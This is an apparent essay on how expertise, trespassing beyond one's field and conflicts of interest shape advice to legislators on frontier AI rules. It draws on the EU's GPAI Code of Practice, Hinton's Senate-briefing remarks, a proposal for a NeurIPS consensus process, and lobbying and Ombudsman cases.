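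Even specialists find it harder to judge whether the threshold picks out the dangerous models. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) describes three camps among researchers. Some support computing thresholds if legislators design them well, others reject them as a poor proxy for risk, and a third group, which includes Bommasani, would use them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

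The lawyer must decide whether later training by another company counts under the wording, and which of the two companies owes the duties. The economist can estimate costs and incentives, including whether developers would train models just below the threshold. Suppose, with invented figures, that a duty costs the industry $50 million a year and might prevent an accident costing $1 billion. In purely financial terms, the duty is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of that accident by at least five percentage points. For an accident costing $1 trillion, a reduction of one in 20,000 would be enough. The economist can do this calculation, but someone else has to supply the probabilities, and nobody has good data on the largest accidents.

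| Person | Can answer | Needs others to say |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientist | How much computing a model used, and how fast the line will date | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Lawyer | Which companies the wording covers, and whether a court could apply it | Whether the models it covers are dangerous |
| Economist | What the duty would cost, and how developers might avoid it | How likely a disaster is |
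| Elected official | How much risk and cost the public should bear | What the risks and costs are |

Elected officials have no special knowledge of how much risk is acceptable, but they make that decision because voters who dislike it can vote them out, which voters cannot do to a computer scientist.

### Trespassing and deference

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne made the idea of trespassing well known. Ballantyne and Dunning (2018), in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts’ Turf*, give the example of Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who promoted the health benefits of vitamin C although medical experts denied them. Ballantyne (2019), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, argues that such cases are widespread because much research now crosses disciplines. Many questions are "hybridized", meaning a good answer needs evidence and skills from more than one field. A specialist in one of those fields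 knows more than a layperson and may therefore overlook the evidence and skills they lack. But a group that covers all the necessary fields can answer the question without trespassing.

Levy and Varley are more forgiving in *Mind the guardrails*. They think that experts who move into another field have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised, but that they must also know when and to whom to defer, and take the field's existing debates very seriously. By this standard, a machine-learning researcher could tell a committee how liability lawyers disagree about a clause, but should not announce a solution without reading what those lawyers wrote.

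In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work fluently without doing it. Collins had spent decades among physicists who study gravitational waves. In a 2006 test, he and one of these physicists answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine others in the field tried to tell them apart. Seven were unsure, and two thought Collins was the physicist.

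Many people who advise on frontier AI need interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field fluently without being able to practise it. A computer scientist who has worked with lawyers for years may understand why a legal definition would fail in court without being able to write a better one. But Collins became fluent through long immersion, and an adviser cannot gain that fluency by briefly studying the AI Act.

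Collins and Evans also count experience without credentials as expertise. They cite English sheep farmers who, after the Chernobyl disaster, knew things about grazing on their hills that government scientists had missed. Similarly, a long-serving committee clerk with no law degree may know better than a professor which duties an agency will fail to enforce.

### Honest brokers and advocates

An adviser can stay entirely within one field and still mislead a legislator about the choices available. This is the main concern of the political scientist Roger Pielke. Pielke, in *The Honest Broker*, a book from 2007, sets out a range of roles that scientists can choose from:

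- The pure scientist publishes research and leaves others to use it.
- The science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers.
- The issue advocate argues for a particular policy.
- The honest broker explains the available options, and may add some that nobody had considered.

Pielke objects to scientists who present a political preference as the only scientifically sound choice, not to those who advocate openly. The Ecological Society of America's *Science’s honest brokers* (2009) summarises his argument that several options are often scientifically viable and differ only in their politics. He calls scientists who hide their advocacy in this way stealth issue advocates and thinks they damage the credibility of science.

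Facts can settle some decisions almost by themselves. In Pielke's example, a group of people hear that a tornado is approaching. They all want to survive, so they mostly need to know where it is going. But in a dispute about abortion, people disagree about values, and more data will not resolve the dispute. Decisions about frontier AI have elements of both. Almost nobody wants a model to help with a biological attack, but people differ on how much innovation or open research they would give up to make one less likely.

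*The Honest Broker* (2013), a review of the book of the same title, suggests that David King, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, laid out options for Tony Blair during the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic. The reviewer's evidence is a talk by King himself, and few advisers would describe themselves as stealth advocates.

*Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, questions whether the distinction matters much in practice, because policymakers assume every adviser has an interest and are not troubled by it. This may be true of experienced members, but it is less likely to be true of a legislative assistant who covers six subjects and is hearing about model evaluations for the first time.

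### Who decides what is technical

Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard questions whether anyone can separate the science from the policy beforehand. For *The Fifth Branch* (1990), she studied the scientific committees that advise American regulators, such as the Environmental Protection Agency. She found that they routinely made judgments that were partly about policy, and that advisers and agencies negotiated over which parts to call science. The label affects who has authority, because a question labelled "scientific" goes to the experts and the public has less reason to think it may take part.

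In *Speaking Honestly to Power*, Jasanoff (2008) reviewed Pielke's book about the "honest broker", an expert who offers policymakers a choice of options. Her own research points to a difficulty with this role, because the expert must first decide which options to include. For example, a list of five possible computing thresholds already assumes that the law should use a threshold.

Jasanoff disagrees most directly with Collins and Evans, who want to identify people with real expertise and give them the leading role in the technical part of a decision, while letting everyone take part in the political part. In a 2003 reply to an earlier version of their argument, she objected that dividing decisions this way is itself a political choice, and that the public has a right to question experts even without matching their knowledge.

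In Ballantyne's account, a trespasser lacks knowledge, so more study or a colleague from the other field can help. Pielke's stealth advocate, by contrast, may know everything relevant. For example, a biosecurity specialist who mentions only the evidence for a preferred rule is a stealth advocate but not a trespasser.

Collins and Evans give more usable advice than Jasanoff for a bill with a deadline, because a legislator's office can at least ask which parts of a question have a factual answer. Jasanoff explains why people will dispute which parts those are.

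### The disciplines of the Code's chairs

Most of the thirteen people who drafted the EU's Code came from computer science or AI governance. Marietje Schaake, who chaired the group on risk governance, had been a member of the European Parliament for ten years. Only the two who wrote the copyright rules were lawyers, so nobody with legal training led the work on safety, by far the longest part of the Code.

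Two lawyers at a firm with many technology clients complained early about this mix. In an article for IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, they called the chairs "academically skewed" and worried that practical experience would get too little attention. They calculated that developers made up only about 4 percent of participants, although they said developers "have the expertise" and know how the technology works.

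The article is right that a professor may never have run a safety team under commercial pressure. A developer's engineers know how to test a model and what a test costs, but that does not qualify them to decide how much danger the public should accept. The article also warns against giving equal weight to views "not grounded in technical realities". Lawyers wrote the article, so by its own reasoning someone else should judge which views those are.

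The chairs' rule on outside evaluation is a better test of whether they trespassed, because it went further than the Act. Computer scientists are well placed to say that independent testers find problems developers miss. But whether a code may go further than its statute is a legal question, and how heavy a burden to impose is a political one. The AI Office's lawyers advised on the legal question, and the Commission took responsibility for the political one when it approved the text. Ballantyne would probably consider this an adequate use of expertise from several fields, even though the lawyers worked for the future enforcer and so could not be a neutral check.

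### The dispute over systemic risk

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". No developer can test a model for harm to society as a whole, so someone had to turn this definition into a list of specific risks.

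The chairs did so in their first draft, which named six types of risk:

- cyberattacks;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over a model;
- the use of models to automate AI research;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- large-scale discrimination.

When the AI Office suggested moving this material to its own guidelines, it pointed out that the Act already defined systemic risk. In Jasanoff's terms, the Office was drawing a boundary between officials and experts. Which group should decide what systemic risk meant depended on whether the question was one of interpreting the statute or of knowing what models can do.

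The list stayed in the Code but became shorter. In the final version, signatories with the most advanced models must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but large-scale discrimination is no longer on the fixed list.

A reasonable argument for that change is that small and old models can discriminate too, so the risk may not be "specific" to the most advanced ones, as the Act requires. The argument combines a technical fact with a reading of the law, so neither a computer scientist nor a lawyer could make it alone. It also rests on a choice about whose harms every developer must check for, and the chairs had no special authority to make it. They could have published the longer list with the evidence for each risk and let the Commission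 select from it.

Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025) promise in the subtitle of *The AI Act's GPAI Code* to reveal "hidden policy choices". The paper came out four days before the code's third draft, and most of the choices it describes belong to the AI Office and the Commission. These choices concern how a code gains legal effect and what happens if it fails. So the paper is good evidence that officials had wide discretion, but it gives little support to the claim that the chairs disguised policy as science.

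The chairs came closer to advising beyond their competence in their work on outside evaluation. Industry wanted nothing in the Code beyond the Act's explicit requirements, while civil society groups wanted mandatory external assessments. Kutterer and Karathanasis suggest treating extra safeguards as voluntary good practice, which companies could adopt without risking additional penalties. But they acknowledge that this would not settle whether the Act itself already required outside assessment.

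People with legal training wrote the paper, but it still contains a legal slip. It describes signing an adequate code as giving a "presumption of conformity", but the Act, in a passage the paper quotes, reserves that presumption for harmonised standards. Experts can be wrong within their own field, so an office that has consulted one lawyer on a legal question may still want to consult another.

### Hinton's "maybe a year"

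After Senator Sanders's closed briefing in September 2026, a reporter asked Geoffrey Hinton how long lawmakers had to act. "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year," he replied, according to NBC News, as quoted by NDTV Profit. He said that superintelligence was once predicted to be 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and that many researchers now expected it in only a few years.

These reasons alone do not justify moving from "a few years" to "maybe a year". That also requires estimating how long before superintelligence the rules need to be in force, how long Congress takes to pass a law, and how long an agency then needs to apply it. Hinton has no special knowledge of the last two, and a former committee staff director could estimate them better.

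AI researchers know far more than most people about neural networks, but knowing a technology does not necessarily make someone good at predicting its progress. In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. The two questions are close in meaning, yet the answers were 69 years apart. Many forecasts now give much earlier dates, but the gap suggests that the researchers had no reliable method for forecasting.

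In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI became very good at reading scans, but radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors, and hospitals still employ them. Hinton later accepted that he had spoken too broadly and got the timing wrong. He had understood the technology better than the job it was supposed to replace, which is the kind of gap Ballantyne warns about.

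None of this shows that he was wrong in 2026. He says he had underestimated AI at other times, and he qualified his claim with "maybe". He also argued openly for slowing down, so Pielke would call him an honest issue advocate. A legislator should treat the year as an informed person's worry and ask for the reasons behind it, particularly before using it to justify anything more burdensome than incident reporting.

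Such figures can lose their caveats when other people repeat the message. In HuffPost Greece's account, Senator Elizabeth Warren, speaking after the same briefing, left out the "maybe" and described the present as the last minutes for gaining meaningful control of AI agents.

In the same week, Hinton told CNN that a kill switch for AI would not hold up in the long run, according to The News International's *Godfather of AI says kill switch won't save us from AI* (2026). This claim was closer to his expertise because it concerns how a very capable system might behave, though nobody can yet test it on a system more intelligent than people. It was also useful to the Senate, which had just considered a kill-switch bill. Hinton could say that the mechanism might eventually fail without saying whether Congress should require it in the meantime.

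### Objections to staying in one's field

The newness of AI safety is a fair objection to judging advisers by their degrees. No university has long-established professors of loss of control, and the first people to study it had to come from other fields. Advisers can still go beyond their competence, because most frontier bills also deal with subjects that have established experts whom a newcomer to AI safety can consult, such as liability, insurance, computer security and infectious disease.

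New fields also raise a harder problem, which is that experts may dismiss work they have not studied. Ballantyne accepts that he may dismiss astrologers, although they have skills he lacks, because he considers their methods unreliable. In *On epistemic trespassing and intellectual modesty*, a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, a critic replies that this reasoning convinces only people who already reject astrology, and that anyone could use it to dismiss religion or critical theory. The same thing happens in AI, where a researcher who regards extinction risk as speculation may feel free to tell a senator so without having read the arguments, and a safety researcher may dismiss work on discrimination just as easily. Levy and Varley's condition is useful here because, under it, both would have to learn the other side's debate before pronouncing on it.

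A second objection is that if careful experts keep quiet, less careful people will answer. Semafor reported that in September 2026, frontier laboratories and advocacy groups were already giving congressional staff feedback on a Senate safety bill whose text was not yet public. If a scientist declines to comment on the liability clause, some company's lawyer will write it instead.

This is a strong reason for experts to speak, though it does little to justify false confidence. An expert can answer the technical part, say what remains open and name two people who could address it. If a hurried legislative office doesn't call either of them, a tentative opinion, clearly marked as one, is probably better for the bill than silence.

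Lawyers and officials also go beyond their competence on technical questions, and they are criticized less for it. The Code's copyright chapter, drafted by two law professors, requires developers' web crawlers to obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner says what automated programs may collect. Whether that protects a photograph that other people have copied to a hundred other sites is a technical question. The committee analysis of S.B. 53 confused the total number of operations with operations per second. When Senator Rand Paul, an eye doctor by training, blocked the kill-switch bill, he warned that acting in haste could kill innovation and set the country back decades. Senators may vote on economic forecasts like this one, but holding office doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

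These examples hardly justify computer scientists advising outside their field, since they show what goes wrong when people do so unaided. But they also suggest that training helps on both sides. Ballantyne and Dunning describe research in which people with a good working knowledge of the scientific method trusted scientific conclusions more and deferred to them more.

### Remedies within an office's reach

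The easiest remedy is for advisers to state the limits of their expertise, but this may not be enough. *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony* (2022) argues that expert witnesses in court must not testify outside their expertise at all, even if they add "I am not speaking as an expert on this." The jury has already heard the witness introduced as an expert and may give the opinion extra weight anyway.

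Congress has fewer safeguards than a court. No judge excludes an answer that strays from the witness's subject, and the next member may spend all five minutes on something else. But many people work on a bill before it becomes law, and staff can check a doubtful claim the next day if the witness has flagged it. A general disclaimer at the start helps little with that. If the witness instead says, "I tested this model, but I have not studied what audits cost," staff know to call someone who has studied audit costs. The same article suggests looking at an expert's credentials and track record, which an aide can do in half an hour.

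Separating findings from recommendations is harder. Written testimony could put the witness's findings in one part and recommendations in another, and state the value judgment that connects them. "The model helped novices complete a dangerous task more often" is a finding. "Congress should therefore require an audit" is a recommendation, and it depends on the belief that the added danger outweighs the cost of the audit. A member of Congress could then accept the finding and reject the recommendation without disputing the science.

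The International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations, but that does not make it neutral. Its writers choose which risks get a chapter and which comparisons to include, and those choices can steer the reader.

Mixed teams address the lack of knowledge most directly. For a computing threshold, the computer scientist could estimate which models qualify, the lawyer could write the definition and the economist could look for ways around it, before the legislator decides how strict to be. Teams take longer, and small organisations may not have three specialists to send. Team members can also defer to their most famous colleague. If all of them sign every page, a reader cannot tell whether the economist wrote the paragraph on costs or only failed to object to it. Signing the parts separately would fix this with little extra work, and the Code already does this in part, since each of its three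 chapters has its own named authors.

### A consensus from NeurIPS

Another problem is that legislators hear from individual researchers and cannot tell how many others agree. Bommasani wants NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, to organise the search for scientific consensus on AI policy. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. In his view, existing bodies produced or summarised evidence, but none was responsible for finding out what the field as a whole accepts. The UN has since created a scientific panel that does part of this.

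He suggests starting with three inexpensive trials:

- a standing working group that would meet throughout the year and present its conclusions at the conference;
- a special track for papers that survey researchers' views or explain why studies conflict;
- public debates, with surveys before and after the conference to measure agreement.

His model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assigns authors to working groups by expertise and seeks agreement through discussion rather than voting. Where authors still disagree, they use standard terms for likelihood and may describe rival interpretations. The IPCC calls its work "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", which is close to what Pielke wants from an honest broker.

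Bommasani gives the choice of model evaluations and the design of thresholds as examples of topics suited to expert advice. The AI Act, for instance, requires developers to use evaluations "reflecting the state of the art" without specifying which qualify. AI researchers could say which tests reliably measure what they are meant to measure, and what each costs to run. Bommasani accepts that science alone cannot settle how much burden a law should impose.

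The conference is less suited to discussing thresholds. Bommasani hopes a broad discussion would produce new options, including thresholds based on properties of the company, such as its size. But predicting how companies would respond to a revenue test is a job for economists and lawyers, few of whom attend NeurIPS. If several thousand computer scientists reached a consensus on that point, they would all be advising outside their expertise, and a legislator would find their consensus harder to question than one person's opinion. The IPCC avoids this problem by assigning the economics of climate policy to a group that includes economists.

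Bommasani answers two objections. Some researchers think a scientific conference should stay out of policy, and he replies that NeurIPS already accepts policy papers. Others think the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 while others see it as an important but normal technology. He points out that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely too, and that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on how to measure it. His example is the widely shared view that openly released models should be judged by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what already exists.

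A third and possibly more serious problem is that a consensus statement could be reliable on evaluations but contain almost nothing about the catastrophes that frontier laws are meant to prevent. Critics of the IPCC say that its search for agreement favours expected outcomes over extreme ones, because experts agree more easily on what is expected. Bommasani concedes that AI experts also disagree most about extreme risks.

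The surveys would avoid that problem because they report disagreement instead of removing it. They are also the quickest of his trials to run. If NeurIPS had asked its members each December how soon they thought Congress needed to act, senators could have seen whether "maybe a year" was a common view among researchers or mainly Hinton's own. The survey would still have needed a question about how much each respondent knew about Congress.

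## How independent are the advisers?

An adviser can speak only about their own field and still have a stake in the outcome. A developer's engineer may know how a model behaves but work for a company that would save money under a weaker rule. Samuel Hammond gave Transformer the example of Nvidia, which employs many chip experts but profits from the chip sales that Congress may restrict.

Legislators can turn instead to universities and non-profit groups. But many of the groups that specialise in catastrophic risks from AI depend on a few large donors, who have their own views about the rules. Both kinds of tie are conflicts of interest because they could bias the advice, even if they don't. A tie is usually easy to show, but its effect on the wording of a law is much harder to prove.

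### What companies spend

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $48.5 million on US lobbying in 2025, slightly more than the final annual budget of the Office of Technology Assessment in today's money. According to Transformer, much of Meta's and Google's spending now goes towards influencing AI rules.

Companies also sponsor briefings for congressional offices that have no technical staff. A briefing can be entirely accurate and still leave out the option that the sponsor likes least.

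### The investigation of the Code

Two campaign groups produced the most detailed account of company influence on frontier rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, which opposes corporate lobbying in Brussels, and the German group LobbyControl published a joint investigation of the EU's Code in April 2025. They interviewed people involved in the drafting, some anonymously, and obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to member states.

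Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* found that developers had much better access to the chairs than anyone else did. It reported that the AI Office invited developers to separate workshops, and that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. The Office had promised to send every participant the minutes, but the report's sources said it never did.

Everyone else took part mainly in large online meetings. They submitted questions in advance and voted on them, and the AI Office usually considered the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Anyone who wanted to speak had to apply for a slot, sometimes before seeing the document under discussion. The secretary general of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but never received one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked for possible allies afterwards.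 Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when they heard that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the main finding. Its spokesperson told Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had used the same channels. This is hard to reconcile with the AI Office's announcements, in which it had justified separate workshops for developers. All participants could send written comments, but only developers could regularly meet as a group with the drafters to discuss the text.

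### Which text changed

The campaign groups compared the third draft, of March 2025, with the earlier ones.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | One of the "other types of risk for potential consideration" |
| Datasets from other companies | Carry out copyright due diligence | Make reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information |
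| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit infringing uses of the model | Make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk |

Google and Microsoft had both asked for the change on discrimination in identical words. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies coordinated their positions. They may instead have copied the sentence from a trade association, but either way the two submissions had the same source. The companies also objected that the copyright measures would make them prove their own compliance.

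These documents show that the companies asked for weaker text and that the text became weaker, but not that the requests caused the changes. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk gave the chairs another reason to drop discrimination from the fixed list. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden", a week after Meta and Google had criticised it. At the same summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could kill AI.

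The companies did not get everything they wanted, since the final Code still requires outside evaluation. An anonymous source who works on AI governance for a non-profit said that companies had resisted outside evaluation far less than the copyright rules. If so, they made the most progress on the rules they resisted most. But copyright owners could also reach the drafters directly, and Peukert's list of meetings includes Getty Images as well as Meta and OpenAI.

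Companies could also refuse to sign. Meta announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue that some in the EU had come to judge the Code's success by how many large American companies signed, which gave those companies a reason to hold out for weaker rules. They also say that in the last weeks a few American companies had private meetings and were the only ones to see the latest text. Nemitz had just retired as a senior Commission official and may have had good information, but the article gives no source for the claim about the meetings and the text.

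### Why developers had a special role

Lawyers writing about the Code for IAPP thought that developers, at about 4 percent of participants, had too little influence. Google likewise complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other groups heavily outweighed developers. The share depends on what one counts, and the campaign groups' figures suggest that a little over 30 of the nearly 400 approved organisations were developers, or about 8 percent. Neither percentage is a good measure of influence, because a company with a seat at a small workshop can have more influence there than several hundred people voting on questions.

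The lawyers' better argument rests on the AI Act, which lets the AI Office invite developers to participate in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may only "support the process". Developers are also the only ones who must comply. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a think tank, told the campaign groups that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all.

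The Act allowed unequal access, and some of it was sensible, because the chairs needed developers to tell them whether a test was feasible and how long it would take. Developers had no comparable claim to special access in deciding which harms they should have to test for, because the people who might suffer those harms know things about them that developers don't. Publishing the minutes would at least have shown which of these subjects the workshops covered.

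### The consultancies

The AI Office hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), to support the drafting of the Code. Wavestone had reportedly said that none of its clients developed general-purpose models. But Corporate Europe Observatory found that Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, in French companies, and that Wavestone won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while already working on the Code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members of CEPS, each paying €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

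How much this matters depends on what the contractors did. Insiders told the groups that the contractors organised meetings, handled communications, and reviewed or summarised written submissions for the drafters. Summarising hundreds of submissions gives a contractor far more influence over the text than booking meetings does, because an argument left out of the summary may never reach the chairs. Wavestone would not describe its tasks, citing its customers' privacy, and the other two contractors did not reply.

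The lawyers writing for IAPP had raised the same concern from the industry's side in November 2024. They did not object to consultants doing administrative work, but thought it would be a problem if consultants screened submissions and drew conclusions from them. Since both developers' lawyers and anti-lobbying campaigners objected to the arrangement, the AI Office would have been wise to publish how the work was divided.

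Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management in Finland, told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants. But he thought the ties could compromise the contractors, and that it was important to know whether the contractors had declared them and whether anyone had checked.

The Commission did not answer the groups' follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), and on 4 June 2025 the groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that they argued the Commission should have rejected any contractor with a commercial interest in the rules. The tender had excluded companies with conflicting interests that might harm their work.

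There seems to be no published decision on the complaint. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, listed three current inquiries on AI when she presented her report for 2025, and none concerned the consultancies, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. She may have decided not to open an inquiry. Her office received 1,241 complaints within its mandate in 2025 and opened 480 inquiries based on complaints, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

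Earlier cases show that a complaint of this kind can improve the next contract, but this one came too late to affect the Code's consultancy contract. In 2020 the Ombudsman found that the Commission should have been "more vigilant" before it hired the asset manager BlackRock to study banking supervision (Agence Europe, *Commission should have been “more vigilant” in the ‘BlackRock’ case*). In 2023 the Commission ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy during an inquiry, because people might think the result was biased. The European Ombudsman (2023) closed that case six and a half months after the complaint. At the same speed, a decision on the Code's consultancies would have come in December 2025, five months after the Code was published.

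### Donors and fellowships

Critics have made a similar charge against donors who worry about AI catastrophes. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was using the Horizon Institute to fund more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from present harms, such as discrimination, to speculative disasters. Some also suspected that rules designed for catastrophic risks would protect the largest developers from competition. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, which made it harder to separate philanthropy from industry.

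Horizon says it chooses fellows for their skills rather than their opinions, and that donors have no part in selecting or placing them. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, publishes its grants, so outsiders can trace much of the money.

These answers deal with direct control, but a donor can have influence without it. People who already worry about catastrophe are more likely to apply for a fellowship known for that concern, so nobody has to tell them what to say. A researcher could test this by comparing the views of successful and unsuccessful applicants, or by checking whether offices changed their priorities after a fellow arrived. Politico showed who paid the fellows but did not identify a clause that changed as a result, so the evidence against donors is weaker than the evidence about the Code. Transformer mentions critics with the opposite complaint,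 that fellowships too often have links to the tech industry.

Advisers' dependence on donors is easiest to see when funding stops. In 2025, the Center for AI Policy's donors stopped giving, and these few private decisions threatened to end its whole programme of meetings with congressional offices.

### Charges against individuals

During the debate on California's S.B. 1047, critics said Dan Hendrycks stood to profit from the bill. He directed the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored it, and he had shares in Gray Swan, a start-up he had co-founded that sells safety testing for AI models. The bill would have required audits, which critics argued would bring such companies more business. In July 2024 Hendrycks announced that he would give up his shares, and challenged venture capitalists who opposed the bill to do the same.

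His response removed the financial interest but not his earlier commitment to the bill, which he had never hidden. Judging advisers by their investments is also difficult, because an expert who already believes that models need testing may well start a company to test them. The shares could then be a result of the opinion rather than its cause.

The European Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, chairman of Siemens's supervisory board, as its special envoy for industrial AI. He advises the Commission rather than legislators, but his report will also cover advanced AI. In June 2026, four campaign groups sent the Commission a letter of complaint, summarised in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026). They pointed to his role at Siemens, which has a large stake in AI, and to his seats on the boards of a company that supplies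 power to data centres and an investment fund with digital holdings. A researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory also claimed that he owned AI shares worth millions of euros.

Siemens had lobbied to exclude products covered by EU machinery rules from the AI Act, according to UA.News' *EU Ombudsman investigates appointment of Siemens chair as AI envoy*, which cites Politico Europe. According to the same report, the Commission defended the appointment by saying that Snabe's findings will be public and open to scrutiny. The Commission had also announced that he would suspend several board roles, including those at Google Cloud and the software company C3.ai, until his term ends in March 2027, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026). He is unpaid as envoy but could still earn income elsewhere. He can also expect to return to the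 suspended board roles, whereas Hendrycks gave up his shares permanently.

The Ombudsman opened an inquiry on 10 September 2026. According to MLex's *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman* (2026), the inquiry concerns the Commission's failure to answer the groups' letter. UA.News describes a broader inquiry into whether the Commission properly assessed and managed the possible conflict. The broader inquiry would require access to internal documents, some of which the Commission had refused to give to members of the European Parliament.

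### What safeguards would have caught

Four common safeguards would have helped in different cases.

| Safeguard | What it would have caught | What it would have missed | Cost in lost expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public declarations of interest | The consultancies' ties, Hendrycks's shares and the donors behind fellows | Developers' private workshops | Low, though some people will not publish their finances |
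| Ban on ties to developers | Snabe's seat at Google Cloud | Donors' influence, and shares in a testing company | High, because it excludes developers' staff and perhaps some outside testers |
| Published submissions | The identical request from Google and Microsoft | Requests made aloud in meetings | Moderate, if companies hold back technical details |
| Balanced panels | Unequal access to the chairs, if the balance covers meetings as well as seats | Undisclosed ties of individual members | Moderate, if some members are chosen for whom they represent |

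#### Declarations

Declarations of interest work only if someone checks them and acts on the result. Snabe's position at Siemens was public from the start, and the dispute is about what the Commission should have done about it. The Commission asked the consultancies that bid whether they had a conflict of interest, but it has not published their answers. It could publish them and lose almost no expertise.

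The Commission already uses stricter checks for the European Defence Fund, which pays for military research. After an earlier inquiry, it began asking the experts who evaluate proposals whether they hold investments in defence companies or have relatives with links to the industry. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission also improved its software to search automatically for undeclared conflicts of interest. Frontier AI advisers could face similar questions and also be asked who pays their salary, which is usually the most important tie for a fellow or a non-profit researcher.

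#### Bans

A ban on ties to developers is easy to enforce against people who work for one, but harder to apply to a consultancy that helps customers use a developer's products. If the AI Office had excluded every contractor with a commercial partnership with Microsoft, Google or Amazon, it would have lost many of the large firms that can run a consultation of this size.

The AI Office wanted the Code's chairs to have no financial interests in the industry. It mostly chose academics, who got some of their practical knowledge from private workshops with developers. A stricter ban would have made the drafters more independent but also more reliant on those workshops. The EU's Scientific Panel faces a similar trade-off, since its members are not allowed to work for a developer but often need developers' cooperation to test an unreleased model. A better rule would keep developers' staff out of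 the drafting but let them answer the drafters' factual questions on the record.

#### Published submissions

The public knows about the identical wording only because someone leaked the papers. If the AI Office had published all submissions, any participant could have noticed the identical wording before the third draft and sent a reply. In Germany, lobbyists must post their most important position papers in a public register.

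Companies would probably say less about their security weaknesses if their comments were public. The AI Office could accept a confidential annex for such details, with a public summary of what it covers. California's working group promised full anonymity, which may have produced franker comments but also hid which ones came from developers.

#### Balanced panels

Balance by political party, as on the board of the Office of Technology Assessment, protects against partisan advice but not against commercial interests. A panel of three non-profit groups and three companies can also look balanced when it is not, because the non-profits may all depend on the same foundation, or the companies may all be customers of one developer. Counting sources of money as well as seats would reveal this, but members would first have to declare who funds them.

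The body that appoints a panel must also decide which interests to balance. If it appoints equal numbers of supporters and opponents of frontier rules, it may fill places with people who know little about the models. Knowledge should count for more than balance on questions about how a test works, but balance matters more on questions about which harms developers must look for, because technical skill alone can't settle them.

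All four safeguards will be needed again when technical standards take over from the Code. The public knew the names of the 13 people who wrote the Code, but the European bodies writing the standards for the AI Act do not have to disclose who works on them and do not publish minutes of their meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this too, and Anjinho opened an inquiry with the letter in European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. Anjinho asked the Commission who belongs to the group preparing the standards, how the bodies' transparency rules work and how it will review the results.
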